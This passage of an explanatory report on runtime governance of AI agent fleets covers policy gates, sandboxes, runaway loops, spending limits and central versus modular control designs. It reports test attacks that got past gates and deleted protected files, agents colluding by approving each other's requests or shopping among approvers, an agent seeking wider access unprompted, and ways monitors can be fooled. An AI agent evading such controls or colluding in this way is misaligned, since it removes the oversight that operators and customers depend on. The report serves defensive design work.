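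The checkers also need independent information. Barings' managers in London would have learned little from a second reviewer who read only Leeson's explanations. A program that approves refunds should look up the order and payment history itself, because the agent's summary could contain the same error that made the refund improper.

### Four roles around one AI agent

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested separate roles around an agent that can run commands and change files on a computer:

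1. A planner drafts an action.
2. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules and doesn't use a language model.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor later reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

The gate, its rules and the log are outside the area where the agent can write, so the agent can't alter its own records as Leeson did. Each approval covers the exact contents of one file and works only once. An operating-system sandbox also limits what the agent's commands can change.

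Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Eight variants of the system each added or changed some protections. The main results cover six of these variants and exclude five disguised operations that could not have run on any system.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
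|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% |
| Gate that accepts only structured requests | 22.2% (4 of 18) | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check of file contents before execution | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| The same, with the sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

A structured request names the operation and its target in fixed fields, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. Only 18 of the attacks could be written as structured requests, so the result for them isn't comparable with the others.

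The first gate stopped 64 attacks, the fuller set of roles stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. The four roles therefore stopped many of the attacks, but without the sandbox almost a third would still have succeeded. Checking the file contents stopped no further disguised attacks because it is meant to catch approval misuse. It raised the share of those attempts that the system blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

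The success rates count an action as permitted if the gate referred it to a person, as though the agent had approved its own request. This is a cautious assumption for an agent running unattended. Counted the same way, the final system had a false-allow rate of 23 percent, which would be 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The 7.7 percent figure covers only the disguised attacks, so it doesn't measure the system's overall safety.

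For comparison, Jing gave three language models the same instruction to require approval before anything dangerous. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. These counts treat a request for confirmation as permission, so they would probably be lower with an attentive person in charge. When Jing presented each case five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. A gate that follows fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same case, though that answer can be wrong.

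### How much the sandbox results prove

Jing calculated the 7.7 percent using a simulation of the sandbox, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 took effect, or 7.6 percent. Jing's simulation had predicted only 3.0 percent for those 66, so the similarity between 7.6 and 7.7 percent is not good evidence that the simulation was accurate. It also predicted that five of the full 94 would succeed, but none of those were among the five that did. One attack deleted a file that the sandbox should have protected.

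A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran the same attacks with the sandbox on and off and obtained 88 usable pairs. The attack worked only with the sandbox off in 45 pairs and only with the sandbox on in none.

The sandbox also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The simulation had refused 11, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox permits. The gate let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory, so some tasks passed the gate and failed when the executor ran them. Giving both controls the same boundary would avoid these refusals, although neither control would then catch a mistake in that boundary.

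### Defects that only testing found

The tests exposed four defects that design reviews had missed:

| Defect | Effect | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A programming error made the gate refuse two kinds of structured request | The system looked stricter, but part of it didn't work | The requests work again |
| An approval covered the description of an action but not the file it would run | Two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy | None of the seven ran |
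| An approval never expired after use | The system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one | It blocked 100% |
| Several processes could write to the audit log at once | Records disappeared | No records lost in repeated tests |

The first defect shows that operators can't tell whether a safety control works from how much it refuses, because a broken gate can still be excellent at stopping attacks. The second defect resembles the AWS outage, in which a program also acted without repeating an earlier check.

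The audit log lost 9.66 percent of its records when two processes wrote at once, 21.93 percent with four and 31.32 percent with eight. The main tests ran one action at a time and recorded every step, so they did not reveal the problem. Clark and Wilson had anticipated this kind of failure when they required programs to run one at a time or behave as if they did. Jing's repair, which makes each process wait for a lock before writing, eliminated the losses with up to eight writers but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A retailer with many agents would have simultaneous writers all day, so it should test its log under that load.

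The log also slows down the gate as it grows. With 50,000 entries, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce that many entries within a month or two. A better search method cut the time to find the oldest record to 228 milliseconds, and the time to find a recent approval from 164 milliseconds to less than one. In a fleet with separate control loops, this delay would be an indirect conflict between the behavior and health controllers. The behavior controller's records would lengthen reply times, and the health controller might respond by adding agents, which would fill the log even faster.

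### Limits of the experiment

The experiment has one author and used one Windows computer, and the longest continuous test lasted 24 hours. Jing finalized the test cases before evaluating any version of the system. But Jing then used the results to repair the system, so the final version might do worse on new attacks. Attackers who could study the gate and adapt might also do better than a fixed list of cases.

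The experiment also assumes that the agent can't modify the gate, the rules or the log. Jing's own testing showed that such an assumption can fail. During one run without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and excluded such cases from later runs.

### Why a chain of checks doesn't test a split by domain

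In Jing's design, the planner, gate, executor and auditor handle the same action one after another. In a split by domain, the cost, health and behavior controllers measure different things and adjust different settings while the agent keeps working. Jing's experiment has no controller that reacts to spending or response times, so it can't show whether two controllers would amplify each other's corrections.

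The gate also checks each action separately, so it would miss a rush of small refunds like the one described earlier. Whether the retailer catches the rush depends on how it divides information and authority among its loops, which the experiment doesn't test. Leeson's funding requests grew in a similar way, and London could have stopped them by limiting the total, without understanding any individual trade.

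Splitting oversight by domain doesn't provide a second check on an action. If only the behavior controller reviews refunds, its 10 percent miss rate is the fleet's miss rate for refunds, no matter how well the other two controllers work. The retailer can combine the two ideas by using a chain like Jing's inside the behavior loop. The fall from 98.3 to 7.7 percent supports doing this, but it is not evidence for or against separate controllers for spending and infrastructure.

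### Agents that approve one another

Separation of duties assumes that two parties won't cooperate to break the rules. In a 2026 analysis quoted by Jing, the company Kovrr points out that people can't approve their own requests but agents "can, by routing through each other." For example, one refund agent might send its requests to a second agent and approve the second agent's requests in return. Each refund would have two names on it, but no independent party would have reviewed it.

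This doesn't require the agents to plan anything. Two copies of the same model may accept the same bad argument. An attacker who controls one agent may also be able to influence the other through the text of the request. Jing's experiment excludes collusion, so it doesn't estimate how often either would happen. Persuasion at least wouldn't work on the policy gate, because it applies fixed rules whatever justification the request gives.

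An agent that can choose its approver can also try another one after a refusal. If each approver independently misses 10 percent of improper requests, the chance that at least one of *k* approvers will approve an improper request is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 41 percent for five approvers and 65 percent for ten. A larger pool of approvers therefore makes the system less safe. The retailer can prevent this by assigning the approver and making a refusal apply to the refund itself, however the agent rewords the request.

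NIST suggests rotating who gives the second approval, to make it harder for two employees to collude. Rotating among identical copies of a model would help much less, since every copy has the same weaknesses. Rotating among different models, or between models and people, would be more useful.

The retailer can find some bad arrangements by drawing an arrow from each agent to every party that may approve its actions. If the arrows form a loop, the agents in it can approve one another, directly or through intermediaries. The drawing has to cover every system the agents use, and two agents that share a login should count as one party. Removing the loops ensures that each chain of approvals ends with someone or something outside the group, though it doesn't guarantee good decisions.

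That final approver will often be a person, which brings back the problem London had with Leeson. In one unattended test, Jing's agent asked for wider access on its own initiative and failed because nobody was available to grant it. Jing warns that a person might have been persuaded to grant it, but did not measure how often that would happen.

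## Runaway agent loops: one fault seen by three controllers

A policy gate like the one Jing tested checks whether each action is allowed, but an agent can pass every check and still do damage by repeating an allowed action hundreds of times. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, in which model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents keep triggering one another and no firm limit ends the cycle.

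All agents run in a loop, so the fault is that nothing limits it. In the open-source project Bisheng, for example, one piece of code calls the model again whenever its last reply contained a web search request. The code also adds each request to the message history, so the next call is longer. The loop ends only if a reply contains no such request. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on attempts.

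### Searching 6,549 projects for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which looks for such faults without running the code:

1. It translates each project into a common description, because the eight frameworks it covers (libraries for building agents) express the same behavior differently.
2. It draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeat costly calls or lengthen the stored history, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle.
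4. A language model filters out likely false alarms.

They ran it on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The first three steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these to 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). In the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find, for example because it was a framework default.

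The affected projects are only 0.7 percent of the total, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that don't show in the code's structure. Hou and colleagues also found seven faults it had missed, but searched only the 264 projects where it had already flagged something. The filter is also somewhat inconsistent, reporting 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults in three identical runs. The study counts faults in code, so it doesn't show how often runaway loops occur in use.

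### One blank field in the retailer's fleet

Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle, but the purchase date in the order record is blank. The agent submits a return form, the form tool rejects it, and the agent tries again. Assume that the model costs $3 per million input tokens, ignoring output, and that each attempt takes 10 seconds and one model call. The transcript starts at 6,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per attempt. After *n* attempts, the agent has sent

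5,500*n* + 500*n*²

tokens, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples its cost.

| Time | Model calls | Tokens sent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds (an ordinary case) | 8 | 76,000 | $0.23 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 2.1 million | $6.39 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 17.2 million | $51.57 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 66.8 million | $200.34 |

Suppose the fleet has 40 agents, which normally resolve 1,000 cases an hour for $228, and 1 percent of their calls fail. After ten minutes of the kettle loop, each controller has a decent reason to leave the problem to another:

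| Controller | Evidence after ten minutes | Plausible reading | Whose problem it appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Spending is 17% above normal | Failing calls explain the extra charges | Health |
| Health | 5% of calls fail, but every server is up | The form tool is right to reject an incomplete form, so the agent should stop sending it | Behavior |
| Behavior | 60 permitted submissions and no refund | The agent broke no rule and is only wasting money | Cost |

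The health controller can also make things worse if it treats the errors as a sign of a weak service and allows more retries. Suppose the harness allows 20 submissions per form and applies the retry limit to each submission separately. With one retry per submission, the agent stops after 40 model calls, which cost $3.06. If the health controller raises the limit to four retries, the agent makes 100 calls, which cost $16.65.

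Extra capacity has a similar effect when the fault is widespread. If 2 percent of orders have a blank date, each agent gets stuck after 50 cases on average, or about two hours. Replies slow down as more agents get stuck, so the health controller adds copies, which take new cases and get stuck as well.

A count of repeated failures would identify the problem much sooner than any of the three measurements. O'Reilly describes a "retry governor" that cuts off an agent's computing budget after, for example, three failed attempts to propose an acceptable action. In this case, it would end the loop after half a minute, at a cost of 6 cents. The retailer would still have to make one controller responsible for the count and send the case to someone who can fill in the date.

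### What each limit misses

Most frameworks already provide some kind of limit. LangChain and CrewAI cap an agent's iterations, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangGraph limits the steps in a workflow. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these limits out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. The table applies four made-up limits to the kettle loop.

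| Limit | When the kettle loop stops | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns per case | After $0.93 | Expensive single turns; outer loops that start the count again |
| 10 minutes per case | After $6.39 | Many calls made at once |
| 500,000 tokens per case | After 26 calls and $1.44 | Charges for anything other than the model |
| $8,000 a day for the fleet | Hours later, along with every other agent | Charges that haven't reached the bill yet |

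A turn limit takes little compute and is easy to check, but it has to cover the right loop. Suppose a reviewing agent sends each unsatisfactory draft back to a refund agent that may take 20 turns per draft. If nothing limits the number of drafts, the total number of turns is unlimited even though the refund agent stays within its own limit. Restarts can have the same effect if Kubernetes replaces each stopped agent with a new copy that counts from zero.

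A time limit may not prevent large losses when an agent spends quickly. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. A financial-services provider had an agent correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent reached a corrupted blank value, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. That is over four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each, so the agent could have spent thousands of dollars even with a ten-minute limit. It could also write directly to billing databases, so a budget alone would not have protected the transactions.

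Token budgets don't cover what an agent buys through its tools. In May, an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized cloud infrastructure within 24 hours, according to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026). Waxell, which sells agent controls, points out that a limit on model calls would not have counted those charges.

A spending cap could include cloud costs, but the billing figures may arrive too late to stop a runaway agent. AWS records a request for a new machine within minutes, whereas the cost takes about a day to appear in the billing data. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on the requests. Another option is to estimate each action's cost and deduct it from the budget before the action runs.

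A prepaid balance doesn't cap an agent's spending if it refills automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, the agent's prepaid balance charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

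Because these limits miss different things, operators need several. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, combines a token cap with step limits, spending alerts and a breaker that cuts off a failing tool. Financial harm also makes up a fairly small share of recorded incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* classifies 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm. Financial harm accounts for 19 of them in the report's text but 10 in its chart, while deleted data and code account for 65 or 69.

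### How limits affect success

A tight limit can stop agents that would have succeeded. *The Default Trap* (2026) measured how many airline customer-service tasks a Gemini agent had completed after a given number of responses. Without a prepared plan, the agent had completed 7.7 percent of tasks after 10 responses and 30.8 percent after 20, with no further gain by 60. A limit of 20 would therefore have lost no successes, but a limit of 10 would have lost three-quarters of them. With one kind of plan, however, success rose from 28.2 percent after 20 responses to 33.3 percent after 60.

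The right limit also varies by task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied simulated limits of 10,000 to 5 million tokens to recorded runs. On one set of tasks, gains slowed considerably after 150,000 tokens, while on another, the success rate had barely reached 5 percent by then. The retailer could test limits on its own past cases in the same way, although agents might work differently if they knew about the limit.

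Telling an agent its budget isn't enough to make it stay within that budget. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models used more tool calls than their instructions allowed. Agents are also poor at predicting what they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse management. At each turn, the model had to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. The models usually guessed too low. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

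Although these warnings came late, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, so newer models may estimate better.

A generous budget doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish, either. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asked agents to package their abilities in a cheap, reusable form, reports that removing the token limit helped some agents substantially, but one running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite submitted a partial file with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The effect of several limits at once is less clear. The retailer's three controllers would jointly limit tool calls, tokens and time, but *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studied limits on tool calls and left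 that combination to future work.

### When the budget runs out after a payment

The timing of a cut can matter more than its size. Suppose an agent is refunding $240 for the broken coffee machine:

1. On its eighth turn, the agent tells the payment service to send the money.
2. The payment service sends it.
3. The fleet reaches its daily cap, and the cost controller cuts off the model.
4. The agent never takes its ninth turn, in which it would have recorded the refund, or its tenth, in which it would have told the customer.

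The next day, the customer asks where the money is. A new agent finds no refund in the order record and pays another $240. The two missing turns would have cost about 9 cents at the prices above, so the cut loses money on average if more than about one in 2,800 such cuts leads to a double payment.

A checkpoint, a saved record of the work's progress, can prevent this. Before paying, the harness should save "about to send $240, refund R-481", and it should include the refund number in the payment request. If it saved the checkpoint only after paying, the run could be cut off between the two steps. When a run stops, the next agent reads the checkpoint and asks the payment service for the status of R-481. The payment service should also refuse to pay the same refund number twice, in case the agent requests it again anyway.

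Before letting a payment start, the retailer can also reserve enough budget to finish the case. The last three turns need 42,000 tokens, so a reserve of 84,000, or 25 cents, is enough to repeat each one once. The harness should base this figure on past cases, because agents often underestimate how many tokens they need. It must also deduct each reserve from the shared cap immediately, or all 40 agents could reserve the same last 25 cents. The reserve should cover only the listed finishing steps, so that a runaway loop can't use it.

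If the agent can't finish, a compensating action can offset what it has already done. For example, if the agent has set aside a replacement coffee machine but can't complete the order, the harness can release the machine for sale. A refund is harder to recover once it reaches the customer's account, so completing the refund record is usually better than trying to reverse the payment. Compensating actions can fail too, so they need their own checkpoint and reserve.

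A simpler protection is to have the refund tool send the payment and write the record itself, with no model call in between. A spending cap then can't interrupt the work between the two steps, but a crash still could, so the tool also needs the checkpoint.

The reason for a stop should also determine how abrupt it is. When the fleet reaches its spending cap, the cost controller can block new payments and let agents finish those already underway. If the behavior controller suspects fraud, it should cut off payments immediately and have a person use the checkpoints to sort out any unfinished records.

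## Agent governance designs: separate modules or one decision point

Each of the retailer's controllers had only part of the evidence, so each could reasonably leave the kettle loop for another to handle. Designers of agent governance software address this problem in two main ways. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has separate modules for policy, identity, runtime supervision and reliability. Other designs send every proposed action to one program that has all the evidence, and use the remaining controls only to carry out its decisions.

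### Microsoft's modules and their levers

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced the open-source project on April 2, 2026, with seven packages. A week later, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog, listed nine. Companies can install each one separately. Five of them control running agents:

- Agent OS, the policy engine, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It can block the call, ask people to approve it or lower the agent's trust level. In mosiddi's example, an agent may make at most 100 calls a minute, and deleting a record takes two approvals.
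- Agent Mesh, the identity layer, gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning trust.
- Agent Hypervisor sorts agents into four rings by trust score. An agent below 400 can only read, one above 400 can use standard tools, and one above 700 can coordinate other agents. Each ring also limits running time, memory, processor use and request rate.
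- Agent Runtime supervises running agents, allocates computing resources and has a kill switch.
- Agent SRE, the reliability module, sets targets for service quality and has circuit breakers that contain cascading failures. According to *Agent SRE*, its page in Python's public package library, it also enforces cost limits per task and company budgets, slows agents down automatically and has a kill switch.

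The other packages cover compliance reports, training, plugins and connections to agent frameworks. Sorted by lever, the division of authority looks like this:

| Lever | Modules that can move it |
|---|---|
| Permission for a single action | Agent OS |
| Trust score | Agent Mesh, Agent OS |
| Range of tools an agent may use | Agent Hypervisor, Agent SRE |
| Request rate | Agent OS, Agent Hypervisor, Agent SRE |
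| Computing resources | Agent Hypervisor, Agent Runtime |
| Spending limit | Agent SRE |
| Kill switch | Agent Runtime, Agent SRE |

So the toolkit's modules are separate, but their authority overlaps. This is probably good for the kill switch, since a second way to stop an agent is useful when the first one fails. It is more awkward for the request rate. If the policy allows 100 calls a minute, the ring allows 60 and the automatic throttle allows 30, the agent gets 30, and raising the policy limit to 200 has no effect.

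Several layers of the design use the same trust score, so they are less independent than Microsoft's description of "multiple independent layers" suggests. Suppose the health controller takes a spare refund agent with a score of 450 out of service during a quiet week, and the score drops by a made-up 10 points a day. The score falls below 400 on the sixth day, and the agent loses the refund tool without anyone deciding that it should. When the health controller brings the agent back for a sale, it can read orders but can't pay refunds.

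The standard rings also let an agent that scores 900 or more change policies. Companies can redefine the rings, and the retailer should remove this power from every ring, because an agent that can edit the refund rules could change them to allow refunds they currently prohibit.

### The 99 percent rule

The clearest overlap between reliability and behavior is a safety rule in Agent SRE. As mosiddi describes it, when more than 1 percent of an agent's actions violate policy, its safety indicator drops below 99 percent, and the system automatically restricts what the agent can do until the indicator recovers. The rule is based on the error budget, the amount of failure that engineers tolerate in a service before they stop taking risks with it.

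A reliability module therefore measures behavior and adjusts a behavior control. For the retailer, the health controller could take away the refund tool. The behavior controller might investigate an agent, fix a faulty instruction and restore its access. If Agent SRE still counts last week's violations, it can remove the access again, which puts the two controllers in conflict.

The indicator can also understate safety problems because it is a share of all actions, so harmless actions dilute the harmful ones. If an agent looks up nine records for every refund it pays, and 5 percent of its refunds break policy, only 0.5 percent of its actions do. The indicator stays at 99.5 percent and triggers no response.

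The number of recent actions the indicator covers also matters, but mosiddi's post doesn't specify it. Covering more actions reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real fault. For example, an agent that violates policy in 0.5 percent of its actions on average is within the target. If violations are independent, its measured compliance has about a 9 percent chance of falling below 99 percent over 100 actions, but only about a 1 percent chance over 1,000.

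A cautious engineer might test recovery first, because a restricted agent's indicator can recover without the agent improving. Three violations in 200 actions put the indicator at 98.5 percent. If the system then limits the agent to looking up orders, 100 clean lookups bring the indicator back to 99 percent, and the agent regains the refund tool even though its original fault remains. A person or a separate test should confirm the repair before the system restores access.

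### Why Microsoft added a common specification

Microsoft has since added a module called the Agent Control Specification. In its announcement, Microsoft complains that companies' enforcement of rules on agents is "scattered, framework-specific, and disconnected from the broader context" of what an agent is doing. Companies put some rules in the agent's instructions, which the agent may ignore, and others in application code, where a security team can't easily find them. Classifiers often check text without information about which tool the agent is about to use. General policy engines don't model an agent's loop, so someone else has to decide when to consult them.

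Microsoft's example is a login token for the messaging service Slack. The token is harmless when an agent posts a meeting summary, but dangerous once the same agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the token is valid for Slack.

The specification lets a company write its rules in one file that works with different agent frameworks. The file can attach rules to eight points: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the agent gives its final answer, and when it shuts down. At each point, a policy can allow, deny or escalate the step, or issue a warning. If a check breaks, the step is blocked.

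This puts the rules in one place, but not the evidence. Each check is separate, so the software that runs the agent must pass in a snapshot of everything relevant, such as earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data so far. If the snapshot leaves out the confidential document, even a well-written Slack rule can't work.

The toolkit also doesn't correlate sequences of individually allowed actions that form a malicious workflow, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. Its next version will use the specification as its policy language and keep the existing identity, sandboxing and audit functions. The announcement doesn't mention Agent SRE's cost limits or its 99 percent rule, so the overlap with reliability may well remain.

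### Tallam's five planes

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, goes further and centralizes the decision itself. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, using four kinds of information:

- the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the agent is acting
- the agent's current plan
- what has already happened in the session
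- earlier decisions

It then sends an instruction to each of four other planes. The network plane controls which services the agent can reach, the identity plane issues its credentials, the endpoint plane checks the machine it runs on, and the data plane limits which records it can retrieve. Companies already have all four kinds of control. In Tallam's design, these controls no longer make their own policy decisions, but an action still fails if a plane it depends on can't carry out its instruction.

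Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, send it to a person, defer it, change its details, reduce the agent's permissions or reverse something the agent has done. It can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals the record.

Delegation can only reduce authority. If *K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*ₙ are the permissions of each party in the chain, the last agent can use only

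*K*\* = *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Suppose a support manager who can read orders, pay refunds and edit accounts lets an agent read orders and pay refunds. That agent asks a second agent to check a photograph and passes on only the permission to read orders. An attacker who takes over the second agent can't use it to pay a refund, even if that agent's own login would normally allow refunds.

Spending and infrastructure health are mostly outside this design. Tallam excludes attacks that exhaust a system's resources and offers only rate limits as partial protection. The architecture therefore supports combining security decisions but leaves open whether the same program should also control the budget.

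### How separate approvals can add up to a violation

Tallam argues against separate decisions because each one uses partial information. Suppose an agent reads a confidential quarterly report and then emails a summary to someone outside the company. The network control approves because the mail server is a permitted destination. The identity control finds a valid login, the endpoint control finds a healthy machine, and the data control confirms that the user may read the report. All four checks are correct, but confidential information still leaves the company.

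A joint decision can prevent this. As soon as the agent reads the report, the reasoning plane removes the agent's permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, so the agent lacks permission when it tries to send the email.

Forrester's case of five agents that each contact the same customer once is a harder test, because the actions belong to different agents. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if agent *i* contacts the customer today and 0 if it doesn't. The separate limits require *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 for each agent, whereas the company's policy requires

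*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ ≤ 1

Of the 32 combinations of contacts that satisfy the separate limits, only six satisfy the policy. Checking each agent more strictly against its own limit won't help, since no agent exceeds its limit.

Tallam's architecture may not pass this test. Its rules mostly concern one session or one chain of delegation, and agents for five product lines would normally have five sessions. Tallam also places a copy of the reasoning plane next to each agent to keep decisions fast, so each copy could approve one message without a record of the other four. To prevent this, the copies would have to share a contact history, and checking it could bring back the network delay that the placement was meant to avoid.

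*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) includes such a shared record in its design. A single policy engine evaluates each proposed action using the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action itself and information about all the company's agents. The paper gives the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal can pass a task to a trading agent without either one breaking its own rules, so the engine needs a record of both.

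Even this design can fail the contact test if the record updates slowly. An implementation by Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, lets parts of the system be briefly out of date, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. If updates take two seconds and each of the five agents tries to contact every customer at a random time in an eight-hour day, about 35 customers in 100,000 would get more than one message. If all five agents start their mailings at nine o'clock, nearly every customer could. To prevent this, the system has to check the record and reserve the day's contact in a single step.

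Separate controllers can also pass the test. The retailer could give each agent its own weekday, which guarantees at most one message a day from Monday to Friday without the agents having to communicate. However, an urgent message may have to wait a week. Alternatively, the retailer could keep the five controllers and have them all reserve contacts in one shared log.

Forrester describes a similar fix for an agent that splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to stay under a $1,000 limit. The fix ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice. The program that enforces this rule needs no information about the agent's plan or the rest of its session.

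The argument from partial views is sound, but it shows only that enforcing a limit on a total requires either a shared record or shares fixed in advance. A central decider is one way to provide that record, and it becomes more attractive when the company can't list the important totals beforehand.

### Failure, attack and concentrated power

If the central program must approve every action, its failure stops every agent. Kaptein and colleagues call their policy engine a single point of failure and recommend backup copies, health monitoring and timeouts that block an action if the engine doesn't respond.

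Separate approvals have a similar problem, though, if an action needs all of them. Suppose each component is independently available 99.9 percent of the time:

| Components an action needs | Hours unavailable per year |
|---|---|
| One central decider | 9 |
| Four separate approvals | 35 |
| One central decider and four planes that carry out its decision | 44 |
| One central decider and one such plane | 18 |

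Tallam's design matches the third row if the action must wait for all four planes. For less sensitive actions, a company can let some planes finish after the action and reverse it if one of them fails, which brings the total closer to the last row. This works for a calendar entry but poorly for a payment or an email.

Placing a copy of the decider next to each agent also helps, because a crash then stops only one agent. But if the copies shared a contact log, they would all depend on it, and if it failed, they would have to stop contacting customers or risk sending duplicates. A company can limit the damage by using the log only for rules that need it, so that an agent can still look up orders while the log is down.

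An attack is more serious than a crash. Tallam writes that a compromised reasoning plane would be "catastrophic", since the attacker would control every decision. As protection, Tallam proposes that the plane always give the same answer to the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun past decisions and find any that don't match the policy. This works only if the attacker can't alter the records, and the auditor would find improper refunds only after the money has gone.

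Honest mistakes in a policy spread just as widely, because a policy change in Kaptein and colleagues' design affects all agents immediately. They advise companies to run a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, and to compare the results with past cases before letting it block anything.

Concentrating decisions also raises the earlier worry that a controller responsible for both money and safety will trade one for the other. Kaptein and colleagues' formula for a single step doesn't allow this. If policy *j* gives the action a probability *p*ⱼ of being a violation, the combined score is

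*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The combined score can never be lower than the highest individual score, so an action's low cost can't offset a high score from another policy. But the combined score can be much higher than any individual score. Ten policies that each give a score of 5 percent produce a combined score of 40 percent, so the engine may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so two policies that detect the same problem count it twice.

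The same trade-off applies to the whole fleet, where the goal is to complete as much valuable work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations under a budget. This goal rewards an engine for using the violation budget on the most valuable tasks. The retailer might accept late replies to customers in exchange for more valuable work, but not payments to strangers, so the most serious violations need their own fixed limit.

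### Two designs that divide the work around the decision

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) use one program to approve actions but keep it separate from four other functions: finding a company's agents, proving their identity, recording what happened, and checking each agent's components. They argue that a design merging these functions "inherits the worst failure mode of each".

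Their system records any action that no policy covers, so that people can decide whether to permit it. The recorder keeps one row per type of action instead of one per attempt, so that an agent that keeps retrying a refused action can't fill the table. Recording is separate from approval, so a bug in the recorder loses some information but doesn't stop any agents.

Each separate function needs its own test. Oswal and Cadeddu report that the program that verified their records once checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed that it was ready. That status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces no errors. The retailer could guard against this by regularly submitting a fake refund request that its behavior controller should refuse.

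Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) divides the decision process itself. One layer of agents proposes an action, a second decides by applying fixed policies, and a third issues the permission. The agents can't edit the policies. Two people must sign to loosen a policy, but either of them can tighten it alone and immediately. This suits the refund ceiling well, because the retailer can lower it within seconds during a fraud but needs both signatures to raise it.

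Goujon acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the deciding layer can still expand what agents are allowed to do. The layer that issues permissions also supplies some of the facts behind the decision, so it could distort the result. These weaknesses are narrower than those of a single program that proposes, decides and issues permissions.

### Measured costs and admitted limits

Published measurements cover only a small part of the cost of these designs:

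| Design | Reported speed | Limits its authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | Under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of policy checks | Doesn't detect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text) that corrupts an agent's reasoning |
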